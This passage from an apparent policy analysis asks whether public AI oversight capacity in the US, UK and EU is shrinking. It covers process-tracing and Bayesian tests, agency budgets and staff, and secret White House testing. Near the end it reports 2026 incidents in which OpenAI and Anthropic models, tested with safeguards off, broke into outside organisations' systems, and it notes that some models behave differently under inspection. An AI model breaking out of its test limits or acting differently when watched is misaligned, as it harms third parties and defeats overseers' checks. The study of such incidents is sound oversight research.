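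A history of needless panics also leaves out cases where early control worked. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies in other countries, where families could only sue afterwards. Dickinson accepts that the law should sometimes change, but wants changes to be "rare, modest, and general". Whether such changes are enough for frontier AI depends largely on how likely it is to cause harm that courts cannot undo.

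*Radical Optionality*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, adds the objection that building the capacity to govern very advanced AI takes years, so a government that waits for the technology to arrive will be too late. Dickinson's argument gives little reason against hiring experts and gathering information now, which a government could do without writing detailed rules.

### If AI spreads slowly

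In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue for restraint because they expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, profoundly but gradually. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion is the tool's widespread adoption by law firms.

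AI takes time to spread because organisations have to satisfy existing regulators and change how they work. A hospital, for example, can't simply replace its radiologists with a new model. Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades", which would give institutions time to adapt.

For catastrophic risks, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay recommends resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders, which would hinder an attacker whether the instructions came from Heron or from a library. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they expect effects nobody can foresee, so institutions need to be able to adapt. They are responding to readers who take "normal" to mean predictable or unimportant.

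Kapoor and Narayanan refined their position in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed that AI was changing the economy slowly but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker can use a new ability immediately. They argue that the risk of misuse depends on whether the ability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been far better than people at finding some software flaws. These tools have helped defenders a great deal, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

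Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They oppose licences for models and bans on open weights, which they think would keep others from catching up for only a few months. But they have little objection to voluntary testing before release, and they favour requirements for transparency and auditing.

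They also admit that the American government's work on resilience has been "underwhelming". Like Pahlka, they blame accumulated procedures, and they warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may be forced into harsher and less effective measures. Their approach would regulate AI companies lightly, but it needs a government that can fund defences and coordinate many agencies.

AI progress since 2025, such as the rapid growth in hacking ability that AISI has measured, is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change. They can reply that this progress is invention, while their forecast is mainly about diffusion. The Hugging Face hack, which happened two months after their second essay, is harder to reconcile with the forecast. The models behind it were experimental, so they caused harm before any customer had adopted them.

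Better defences could still have helped Hugging Face, since good security works against AI agents as well as human criminals. Bonta objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Resilience can reduce the damage from such experiments, but it gives the company running them little reason to be careful.

### What would change their minds

The view that oversight is growing would be weaker if judges ruled that consumer and nuisance law doesn't cover internal testing, or if OpenAI paid a settlement and kept testing as before. It would also be weaker if the new public bodies lost staff, access or powers for several years in a row, because a brief peak in 2024 could not explain a decline that long.

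Dickinson's case would be weaker if an AI system caused irreversible harm that a specific rule would probably have prevented, or if California's start-ups did as well under the state's frontier AI law as similar companies elsewhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor have tried to make predictions that test whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. Their forecast would be in doubt if hospitals, banks and courts handed important decisions to AI within a few years. Their case for resilience would fail if attackers regularly beat well-funded defenders who had the same models. Researchers can't yet test this claim properly in most schools, hospitals and small government agencies, because these still lack the money and staff to defend themselves well.

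## How the explanations can be told apart

Much of the evidence about AI oversight fits several explanations. For example, the EU's AI Office has only a small team to evaluate the most advanced models. Perhaps it couldn't recruit enough experts, companies lobbied for a weak office, or politicians didn't want to pay for a stronger one. To choose between these explanations, a researcher needs evidence that is expected under one but not another.

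### Where the views disagree

One dispute is whether oversight capacity is falling or only growing too slowly. The share of the field that a body covers can shrink in either case, so researchers also need to know how much work the body does. People who think essential parts of oversight were never built would add that a function nobody has ever performed can't decline.

The explanations also differ on whether overseers lack the means or the will to act. This is hard to settle because an overseer's means often depend on the will of whoever funds it. A regulator may want more staff while the minister who sets its budget refuses. Researchers should therefore study the overseer and its funder separately. It also helps to look for cheap measures that an overseer failed to take, such as asking banks how they use AI, because a shortage of money can't easily explain the omission.

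Finally, people disagree about whether past failures of oversight, in fields such as banking and aviation, have the same causes as the problems in AI. If most of those failures shared certain causes, it would be reasonable to expect the same causes in AI. Sceptics can reply that some AI models, unlike bridges, behave differently during an inspection. Even a close parallel only gives researchers a starting expectation, which evidence about AI could overturn.

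### What each explanation predicts

Few supporters of these views have written down exact predictions, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments. Asterisks mark the predictions in each column that conflict most clearly.

| Explanation | Budgets | Staff | Legal powers | Timing | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few means | More money soon improves results* | Overseers can't fill posts they have money for* | Overseers have powers they can't afford to use* | Oversight slips when workloads or private salaries rise | Richer countries oversee AI better* |
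| Company influence | More money changes little* | People move between companies and overseers | Laws contain exemptions that companies wanted | Rules weaken after lobbying | Oversight is weakest where AI companies are strongest* |
| Political choice | Leaders refuse money they could afford to give | Qualified people apply, but leaders don't appoint them* | Leaders repeal, delay or block powers | Rules weaken after a change of government or policy | Equally rich countries differ with their governments' aims |
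| Missing infrastructure | More money helps only after several years* | There are too few trained auditors, in government or outside it | Overseers never had the powers they need* | The gaps were there from the start* | Most countries have similar gaps |
| Decay inside organisations | Checks weaken even if budgets hold steady | Skills fade even if staff numbers hold up | People use their powers less carefully | Checks start out strong and weaken between accidents* | Companies and professions matter more than countries |
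| Nothing is eroding | Budgets rise over several years | Staff numbers grow | New powers and older laws cover more and more | Losses are brief | Most countries make progress |

The first row describes the resource argument. The speed argument differs from it mainly in predicting that extra money would help less.

Comparisons between countries rarely isolate a single cause of weak oversight. The United States is rich and home to most of the leading AI companies, so its overseer should be among the best equipped if lack of money is the cause, and among the weakest if company influence is. Its testing centre has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which fits company influence better. But the American government also wants lighter rules than the British one does, so political choice could explain the small budget too.

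Recruitment records could be more useful, because they can show whether a body couldn't find staff or wasn't allowed to hire them. But if the AI Office asked for 50 posts and the Commission approved 10, the Commission might have been short of money itself.

### Tests for a single case

Process tracing tests an explanation of one case by checking whether each step it predicts left evidence. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four kinds of test, which differ in how much a researcher learns from finding the evidence and from not finding it.

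Suppose Northgate's regulator tests Heron for two weeks instead of the usual six, misses its hacking skills and approves it. The regulator's director later says there was no money for a longer test.

| Test | If the researcher finds the evidence | If the evidence isn't there | Example for the director's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The claim is slightly more likely | It is slightly less likely | Staff complained about their workload that month |
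| Hoop | The claim survives | It is ruled out | The regulator had nearly spent its testing budget |
| Smoking gun | The claim is nearly proved | It is somewhat less likely | An email from that week cancels the long test because of its cost |
| Doubly decisive | The claim is nearly proved and its rivals are ruled out | It is ruled out | Complete, reliable minutes give cost as the only reason |

A hoop test is a test that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. If half the testing budget was unspent, the director's claim is false. If the money was nearly gone, the claim might be true, but a regulator that wanted to please Northgate could also have been short of money.

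The email, by contrast, would be a smoking gun. Finding it would be very strong evidence for the claim, but its absence would mean little, because the director might have cancelled the long test by phone. Doubly decisive evidence is rare, though several weaker tests can sometimes be as decisive together.

A researcher also has to test the rival explanations just as hard. If Northgate persuaded the regulator to shorten the test, the two must have been in contact before the decision, so a first contact a week later would rule this out. A message in which Northgate asked for two weeks and the director agreed would be almost conclusive evidence of persuasion, and the email about cost could then have been a cover story. A researcher who read only the regulator's accounts would miss this.

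Collier warned against applying the four categories too rigidly, because the strength of a piece of evidence depends on what the researcher already knows. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, would drop the categories. They think evidence always supports an explanation to some degree, and that researchers should estimate that degree directly.

### What OpenAI's request for funding shows

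On 2 June 2026 OpenAI asked American policymakers to strengthen CAISI, the testing centre that became CAISSI that autumn. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for permanent legal status, sufficient funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. A company asking for a stronger overseer seems odd, so the request looks like evidence that the centre is weak because it lacks resources, not because companies have captured it.

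Bayes' rule shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose these are the only two explanations and they start out equally likely. The odds then change as follows:

odds of lack of means after the request = odds before × (chance of the request if the centre lacks means ÷ chance of the request if it is captured)

The probabilities in this example are illustrative. Suppose the two explanations, capture and a lack of resources, start out equally likely. If AI companies captured the centre because they want weak oversight, OpenAI would probably not ask for it to get more money, so say the chance of such a request is 10%. If the centre simply lacks resources, OpenAI might well want a more competent tester, so say the chance is 60%. The request is then six times as likely if the centre lacks resources, so the odds become 6:1 in favour of that explanation, and the probability of capture falls from 50%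 to about 14%.

But this depends heavily on what capture means. Fairfield and Charman illustrate the problem with a murder suspect's glove found at the crime scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it.

A company might want a well-funded centre because it expects to influence the centre. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's proposal, gives reasons why such a centre might suit the industry. OpenAI wanted every top model to be tested before release, but said the centre should not "approve or block deployments". It also wanted developers to help work out how to measure some of the risks. Khan argues that if the centre's methods reflected companies' preferences, its findings would give those preferences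 the authority of a government judgement.

If companies think a captured centre is worth funding, the chance that OpenAI would make the request might be 50%.

| What companies would want from a captured centre | Chance of the request if captured | Chance if the centre lacks means | Probability of capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| Good funding and industry-friendly methods | 50% | 60% | 45% |

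In the second case, the request barely changes the estimate, even for a reader with a different starting point. Someone who was 80% sure of capture beforehand would still be 77% sure after learning of the request, whereas in the first case they would be only 40% sure.

A researcher who isn't sure which kind of capture to expect can treat the two kinds as separate explanations. If lack of means starts at a probability of 50% and each kind of capture at 25%, the request raises lack of means to 67%. It lowers capture by companies that want a weak centre to 6%, so it is good evidence against that explanation. It isn't evidence against capture by companies that want a well-funded centre, which rises slightly, to 28%.

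The rest of the proposal is also evidence. The same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to reject plans that would require federal approval before a model's release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Suppose there were an 80% chance that OpenAI would oppose such approval if companies wanted a captured but well-funded centre, and a 50% chance if the centre merely lacked resources. Its opposition would then raise the probability of capture from 45% to 57%, which more than cancels the effect of the request.

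The 50% figure is debatable. A company might oppose government approval because it fears long delays or political censorship. But not every AI company opposes it. According to Khan, eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published one that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

Another part of OpenAI's proposal is harder to interpret. It would let a company release a model without penalty if the centre didn't finish testing it by a legal deadline. Khan objects that the rule would restrain companies least when the centre was most overloaded. But for the same reason, a company hoping to exploit the deadline would want the centre to stay underfunded, and OpenAI asked for its funding to be increased.

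OpenAI's position also changed, and by September it was asking Congress for mandatory national rules that included "alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. This is further evidence against the idea that OpenAI wants a weak overseer. It is weaker evidence against Stigler's kind of capture because well-resourced AI companies already do everything on OpenAI's list, as The Next Web pointed out. Such rules might cost a smaller competitor more.

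None of this shows how much influence OpenAI has. A request is evidence of what a company wants, but Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture also requires a shift in policy. ABC News reported that in November the centre was still getting $10 million a year. If OpenAI largely controlled the centre, one might expect the centre to have received the requested money by then, although Congress often takes longer than five months to change a budget.

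Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that numbers like these are partly arbitrary. The numbers are mainly useful for showing people where they disagree. Two people who argue about whether OpenAI's request disproves capture may agree about OpenAI but have different kinds of capture in mind.

### What typologies and expert surveys can add

A Bayesian comparison is limited by its list of explanations. The example about OpenAI, for instance, left out political choice. A typology, which sorts possible causes into categories, can help researchers notice explanations they have missed.

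*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) reviews earlier research and identifies ten ways in which the use of AI can undermine cybersecurity in public bodies. They include "capacity overload", in which security teams have too few people for the number of threats, and a "governance vacuum", in which no department is responsible for the AI tools that ordinary staff use. Capacity overload resembles the resource argument, while the governance vacuum resembles the view that parts of oversight are missing. The review concerns governments' own use of AI, so it applies only indirectly to the oversight of AI companies.

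The review can establish that researchers have described these problems, and it can show what official guidance leaves out. Salahuddin and colleagues compared their list with five widely used sets of guidelines and found that none gave enough practical detail about staff who use AI tools without permission.

The paper by Salahuddin and colleagues can't show how often each cause occurs or which one matters most. They call the difference in speed between AI adoption and government reform the "master" condition that makes all the others worse, but they haven't tested this yet and plan to do so with interviews and case studies. Their opening example is a 2023 British government warning telling civil servants not to put sensitive data into AI tools, issued months after many had started using them. This fits the speed argument, but a warning takes little time or money to write, so officials may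 instead not have treated the matter as urgent.

The list also leaves out lobbying and deliberate budget cuts. Their absence is not evidence against those explanations, because Salahuddin and colleagues kept only causes specific to AI, and politicians can cut any agency's budget.

Surveys of experts have a different weakness. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts thought that 18 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. They considered AI developers and public bodies most responsible for dealing with the risks, and AI users and the general public most vulnerable.

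This is good evidence of what these experts believe. Saeri and colleagues say the probabilities summarise opinion and are not calibrated against how often such things happen. The 272 answers are also not fully independent, because many of the experts have probably read the same research and the method lets them influence one another.

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask experts why oversight fails, and it is hard to infer the reason from the experts' ratings. They define responsibility as a mixture of being able to deal with a risk, having a duty to, and being in a position where failing to act lets the harm happen. An expert could therefore rate governments as highly responsible while thinking either that they lack the means to act or that they have the means but don't care. A survey about particular cases, with separate questions about means and will, could at least provide better starting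 odds than 50:50 for the two explanations.

### Common mistakes

The comparison should include successes, such as the FDA's device reviews, as well as failures. Researchers are drawn to failures because they leave behind inquiries, lawsuits and angry witnesses, but a condition found in every failure may be just as common where oversight works. Suppose 18 of 20 overseers that failed were short of staff, and so were 72 of 80 that did well. The proportion is 90% in both groups, so the shortage doesn't explain why some failed and others did well.

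Several causes can also operate at once. Companies might lobby against a larger budget, and politicians might agree because they dislike regulation, leaving the overseer without the money for a proper test. An investigator who stopped at the last step would blame only the lack of money. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier recommended newer work by the political scientist Sherry Zaks on explanations that can be true together.

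Fairfield and Charman handle two overlapping causes by turning them into up to five separate explanations, ranging from "almost entirely the first" through "about equal" to "almost entirely the second". This is logically tidy, but someone has to decide where "mostly" ends and "about equal" begins. *Understanding Bayesianism* defends the Bayesian method against critics who have doubted how well it works in practice.

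Explanations are also easy to fit to events that have already happened. The idea that companies might want to fund a captured centre is much older than OpenAI's request, even if it could look like an excuse to keep the theory of capture alive afterwards. Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation. But supporters of the theory can't treat a small budget and a large one as equally good evidence of capture, because then no budget could count against it. They would do better to say now what they expect to happen if Congress increases the centre's funding. If the centre gets ten times as much money and starts publishing findings that delay profitable models, for example, they should become less confident.

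The last problem is missing records. When a body stops publishing, as CAISSI has done with its test reports, researchers can conclude less from failing to find evidence. Suppose that, with open archives, researchers would have an 80% chance of finding a record of company pressure if it had occurred, and no chance if it had not. Finding nothing would then cut the odds of pressure to a fifth of what they were. If most of the archives were closed and the chance of finding a record were only 10%, finding nothing would cut the odds by just a tenth.

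A testing body might stop publishing because it has lost the staff who wrote the reports, because a minister objected to them, or because criminals could use the findings. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation. Other sources can fill some of the gap. AI companies publish reports on their own models, legislatures publish budgets, and former employees sometimes talk to journalists, though those who left unhappy may be the most willing to talk.

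## Whether public oversight capacity is shrinking in the US, the UK and the EU

The American, British and European oversight bodies have existed long enough for some figures on their budgets, staff and output to show a trend. None of the three has shrunk by the measures in the table. But the clearest losses are in the United States, where the testing centre has stopped publishing reports and has had trouble keeping a director.

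| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI: yearly budget | $10 million (2024) | $10 million (November 2026) |
| AISI: technical staff | About 30 (2024) | Over 100 (2026) |
| AI Office: all staff | About 85 (December 2024) | Over 140 (mid-2026) |
| EU countries with both required AI authorities | All 27 due by August 2025 | 9 of 27 (17 June 2026) |

### The American centre's budget

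For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, $55 million for AI research and measurement. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of the House of Representatives urged their colleagues to fund this work fully, puts CAISI's share at $10 million. That figure is a maximum, since the official wording was "up to $10,000,000", as Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* shows.

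Coverage can fall even when the budget stays flat. The centre had testing agreements with two companies in 2024 and five in 2026. If it had spent its whole budget on those companies' models, the amount per company would have fallen from $5 million to $2 million. The actual change is harder to calculate because the centre also studies Chinese models and helps write standards.

The Trump administration has asked Congress for much more. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $16 million on top of a base of $11 million, and 34 new posts. NIST proposed to expand only its AI programme, while cutting the agency's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation (Gates and Szakal, 2026), puts the centre's total slightly higher, at $28 million.

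The White House had asked for more than twice as much money for the centre several months before Trump complained about AI's complexity. This request counters the argument that the White House would be seeking much more money for the centre if that complexity were the real obstacle to oversight.

The new fiscal year began in October, but the money had not arrived by November, when ABC News still put the centre's budget at $10 million. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to give the centre a permanent basis in law but postponed any change to the centre's funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The immediate obstacle to a larger budget was therefore Congress, which often passes spending bills late.

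Extra money might not fill the new posts quickly. Apart from three administrative jobs, they would pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, far less than the top AI companies offer.

### Directors and reports

The centre's leadership has changed repeatedly since the spring of 2026. In April the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November the head of NIST was also serving as the centre's acting director.

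In June the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what the leading models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributed this to several people familiar with the matter. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

NIST's budget submission includes targets for how many frontier model evaluations the centre would publish, which makes it possible to test whether money was the reason.

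| Fiscal year | Target with the extra $16 million | Target without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 |
| 2028 | 10 | 4 |
| 2029 | 12 | 5 |

NIST expected the centre to publish four reports in 2027 even on its existing budget, so a lack of money can't easily explain a complete halt. Staff departures or security concerns might explain part of it. But if the accounts of an instruction to stop are right, the administration chose to halt the reports within months of asking Congress to pay for more.

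### Erosion or relocation?

Losing a function from one office isn't erosion if another office takes it over. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarised a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI.

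The move would formalise a change already under way. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time the first director was dismissed. ABC News reported in November that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

People who see this as relocation can point to a wider change in American policy. In early June 2026, Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes them as a more cautious approach after a period in which companies were relatively unrestricted. The order led to the voluntary testing framework that the White House agreed with the leading AI companies in August.

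Journalists have pieced together much of how that framework works, although the administration has not published it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported the main terms:

- A developer can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, in a nearly finished state.
- The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said that it defines neither condition clearly.
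- Officials from several parts of the administration run the review.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models the June order covers, and the tests used for that decision may be classified.

If this description is accurate, the government may learn more about some models than the centre could have learned alone. The limit on employees' access would be especially useful because it could reduce the risk from models that a company uses internally before release. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's approach. His criticism is some evidence against the idea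 that American oversight is simply disappearing.

The argument that oversight is eroding depends on who can see the results of reviews. Suppose a company called Northgate submits its AI model, Heron, for review, and the reviewers find that it gives useful instructions for making a toxin. They might persuade Northgate to fix it, or decide that the problem is acceptable because they want an American company to stay ahead. An outside expert, or a member of Congress without access to classified material, would have trouble telling which had happened. Representative Lori Trahan argued that this work belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

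The White House has kept its framework for testing AI models secret for longer than the confusion of a new programme would explain. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for documents under the freedom of information law. The White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

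The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models. If Northgate planned to publish Heron's weights, the review might not apply, even though Northgate could never take the weights back. The omission would also exclude the Chinese open models that most worry Washington, although the centre could study those without permission once they were published.

Both readings are partly right because they concern different parts of oversight. The government's ability to find out what a model does has probably moved, and may have grown. Its public reporting has eroded because the centre stopped publishing evaluations. Its ability to judge risks independently has probably weakened too, because officials who work under the president's advisers may find it harder to report unwelcome findings. Being closer to Trump might bring the centre more prominence and money, as some people hope, but that would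 not restore its independence.

The number of qualified testers would be better evidence of oversight capacity than an organisation chart. The US will have more capacity if the centre replaces the three officials and the White House hires its own evaluators. If the officials' posts stay empty, the centre will lack three senior staff as well as a permanent director.

### AISI and the calls for regulation

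The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown much more steadily. It says it receives £66 million a year, has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of British public computing facilities, and offers over £15 million in research grants. It began with £100 million, but that was an initial sum rather than a yearly budget, so the lower figure doesn't indicate a cut.

Technical staff numbers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) have more than tripled since 2024. DSIT (2026), the government department that runs AISI, reported that the institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 models by its July annual report. In April, a minister had given the same figure for models tested. This rounded total doesn't show whether AISI is testing more models each year or examining each one more thoroughly.

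AISI has changed leaders too. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was its interim director in 2026. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), a public letter, shows that it had two directors by the end of November. This turnover doesn't seem to have stopped AISI's testing or publishing, so the departures at CAISSI would be weak evidence of decline if CAISSI's reports had not also halted.

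The British debate is mostly about whether AISI has the right job. In October the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew louder. The following month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage their risks. The committee wants AISI to have legal powers, which hiring more researchers would not provide.

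In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's minister for AI argued for building expertise as well as passing laws (Narayan, 2026). The minister recalled that Britain's first laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. A factory inspectorate followed in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

Britain has more than a hundred technical experts on frontier AI but no law that lets them demand access to a model. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary", but also gave AISI a significant role in developing shared international technical standards, which it can do under its current powers.

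Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should rely less on early access to American models, because the White House showed in September how easily it could interrupt that access. They suggest AISI help build a British AI-testing industry. AISI could maintain Inspect, its free testing software, as a common tool and advise on what testing firms should be able to do. Britain's national accreditation body could then certify qualified firms, and the government could hire them to check AI used in critical infrastructure.

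This plan might address the shortage of trained auditors and would give Britain testing capacity that doesn't depend entirely on one institute. It would not help those firms get access to Heron if Northgate refused. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff. If the same hundred specialists have to test models, develop standards, maintain software and advise a new industry, they may do less of each.

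AISI's capacity to examine a model has therefore probably grown, but its access to models has become less certain. The 17 days without early access were too brief to establish a trend.

### The AI Office and the national authorities

The EU's AI Office grew from about 85 staff in December 2024 to more than 140 by mid-2026. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports that more than 40 of them worked in the office's AI safety unit and that most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. It cites a reply by Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to a member of the European Parliament.

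The Next Web put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people in July, compared with 40 in the other source. Some staff may have left, or the two sources may have counted differently. In a team this small, a difference of four people is enough to obscure several months of growth.

When the Commission established the AI Office in May 2024, it said the office would employ more than 140 people. The office reached that number two years later, which is evidence that it could recruit despite slow hiring and low pay, but weaker evidence that it is the right size. The Commission chose the number before the office had any enforcement experience and before AI agents started breaking into other organisations' computers.

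National governments have made less progress. Each EU country must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, only 9 of the 27 countries had named both.

The count of 9 countries isn't directly comparable with the 8 on the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026, because a country could have a contact point without having named both authorities. The two figures therefore don't show that one more country complied in three months. The count also doesn't measure staffing. A country could name an existing agency without giving it anyone who understands AI, or it could have a capable team but still be waiting for its parliament to pass the necessary law.

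Naming an authority costs much less than testing a frontier model, so a shortage of money doesn't fully explain the delay. Ministries may have disagreed about which agency should get the job, or hesitated to name one that would then ask for a larger budget. The AI Omnibus can't have caused most countries to miss the deadline, because the Commission proposed it more than three months later, in November 2025. But it gave governments that were already late less reason to hurry, because it postponed most of the rules that these authorities will enforce.

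The missing authorities are a gap rather than erosion, because those countries had never assigned these duties to anyone. A firm selling hiring software built on Heron might face an experienced regulator in one country and none in another, even though the same law applies in both.

### How much work has to grow before coverage falls

The AI Office's growth allows a rough calculation of coverage, meaning oversight capacity divided by what there is to oversee. Going from 85 to 140 staff in about 18 months is growth by a factor of 1.65. At a steady rate, the time needed to double would be:

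18 × ln 2 ÷ ln(140 ÷ 85) ≈ 25 months

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete the task if it succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. Dividing 1.65 by 32 gives about 0.05, so the office's coverage appears to have fallen by about 95%.

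Staff numbers can't be compared directly with the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Staff numbers show how much work an office can do, while task length shows how difficult a job one model can manage. A model that can do a 32-hour task doesn't create 32 times as much work for a regulator as one that can do a one-hour task. A lawyer checking whether a company has filed the right documents might need an afternoon for either model.

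Some of the work does grow with task length. Testers have to invent longer tasks, pay for more computing and read much longer records of what an agent did. The useful question is how much extra staff time each doubling adds. If the number of models stays the same, and *g* is the share of extra work that each doubling adds, then:

coverage after 18 months = 1.65 ÷ (1 + *g*)⁵

Coverage starts at 1 in this example.

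| Extra work per doubling (*g*) | Total work after five doublings | Coverage after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 times | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 1.02 |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 0.54 |
| 100% | 32 times | 0.05 |

If the number of models stayed the same, the office would keep up as long as each doubling added no more than about 10% to its work. The number will probably change, though, and if it rose by half over the 18 months, each doubling could add only about 2% before the office fell behind.

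Several details could change the result in either direction. About 100 of the office's 140 staff work outside the safety unit, so total headcount is a poor measure of its ability to test models. Better software could let each evaluator do more. METR mainly measures software tasks, and progress may be slower on other dangerous abilities. To estimate *g*, the office would have to record the staff hours each evaluation takes and compare them for models released a year or more apart.

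The calculation gives some support to the speed argument, which is that AI changes faster than public bodies can adapt. A fairly small increase in the difficulty of each evaluation would cancel out the office's growth. But the calculation doesn't show that such an increase has happened. The 25-month figure also shouldn't be projected forward, because the office was growing towards a planned size. It may now stop growing, or grow much faster if politicians approve new posts.

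### Which explanations fit the figures

The staff figures for AISI and the AI Office are consistent with growing oversight capacity, and they are evidence against the claim that public bodies generally can't hire for this work. However, AISI had unusual freedom over pay and recruitment, and the AI Office's growth doesn't show that it hired the rare specialists it most needs.

Political choice best explains why the American centre stopped publishing reports. It had the money to publish some, and people familiar with the matter said it was told to stop. Political choice explains the centre's other problems less well, because a government that simply wanted a weak testing body would have little reason to request a 150% increase in its budget. The Trump administration seems to want a larger centre that works more closely with the White House and reveals less to the public.

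In Britain and much of the EU, the figures fit missing infrastructure better than institutional erosion. AISI has no right of access and some EU countries have not named their national authorities, so nobody has yet performed these oversight functions. But political choice may still play a part, since a gap can persist because a government prefers it.

The figures don't measure how much influence companies have. The small American budget of $10 million could reflect lobbying, a Congress that passes budgets late, or legislators who care more about other programmes. Closed-door talks on the August framework gave the largest companies a chance to influence it, but the reported terms include limits on their employees that the companies probably wouldn't have chosen. The figures are also a poor test of decay inside organisations, because headcount doesn't measure whether evaluators are becoming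 less careful.

The 2027 budget could help distinguish between some of these explanations. If Congress gives the centre about $27 million and it publishes eight evaluations, as NIST planned, lack of money will seem a bigger part of the problem than it does now. If the centre gets the money and still publishes nothing, lack of money will no longer be a plausible explanation.

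## Whether means or will was lacking in the AI agent incidents of 2026

The agent incidents of 2026 help show how overseers behave when something goes wrong, which budgets and staff numbers can't do. The incidents are useful because the EU, the United States and Britain all had to respond to the same companies and technology within a few weeks. During cybersecurity tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computer systems. The companies had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

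### Who noticed

| Incident | Began | Who noticed, and when | Time before the body running the model noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter outside organisations' systems | April (earliest case) | Anthropic, 24 July | About three months |
| OpenAI's agents take over a dormant German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | Unknown |
| An OpenAI model reaches Australian government systems | 18 June | OpenAI, mid-August | About two months |
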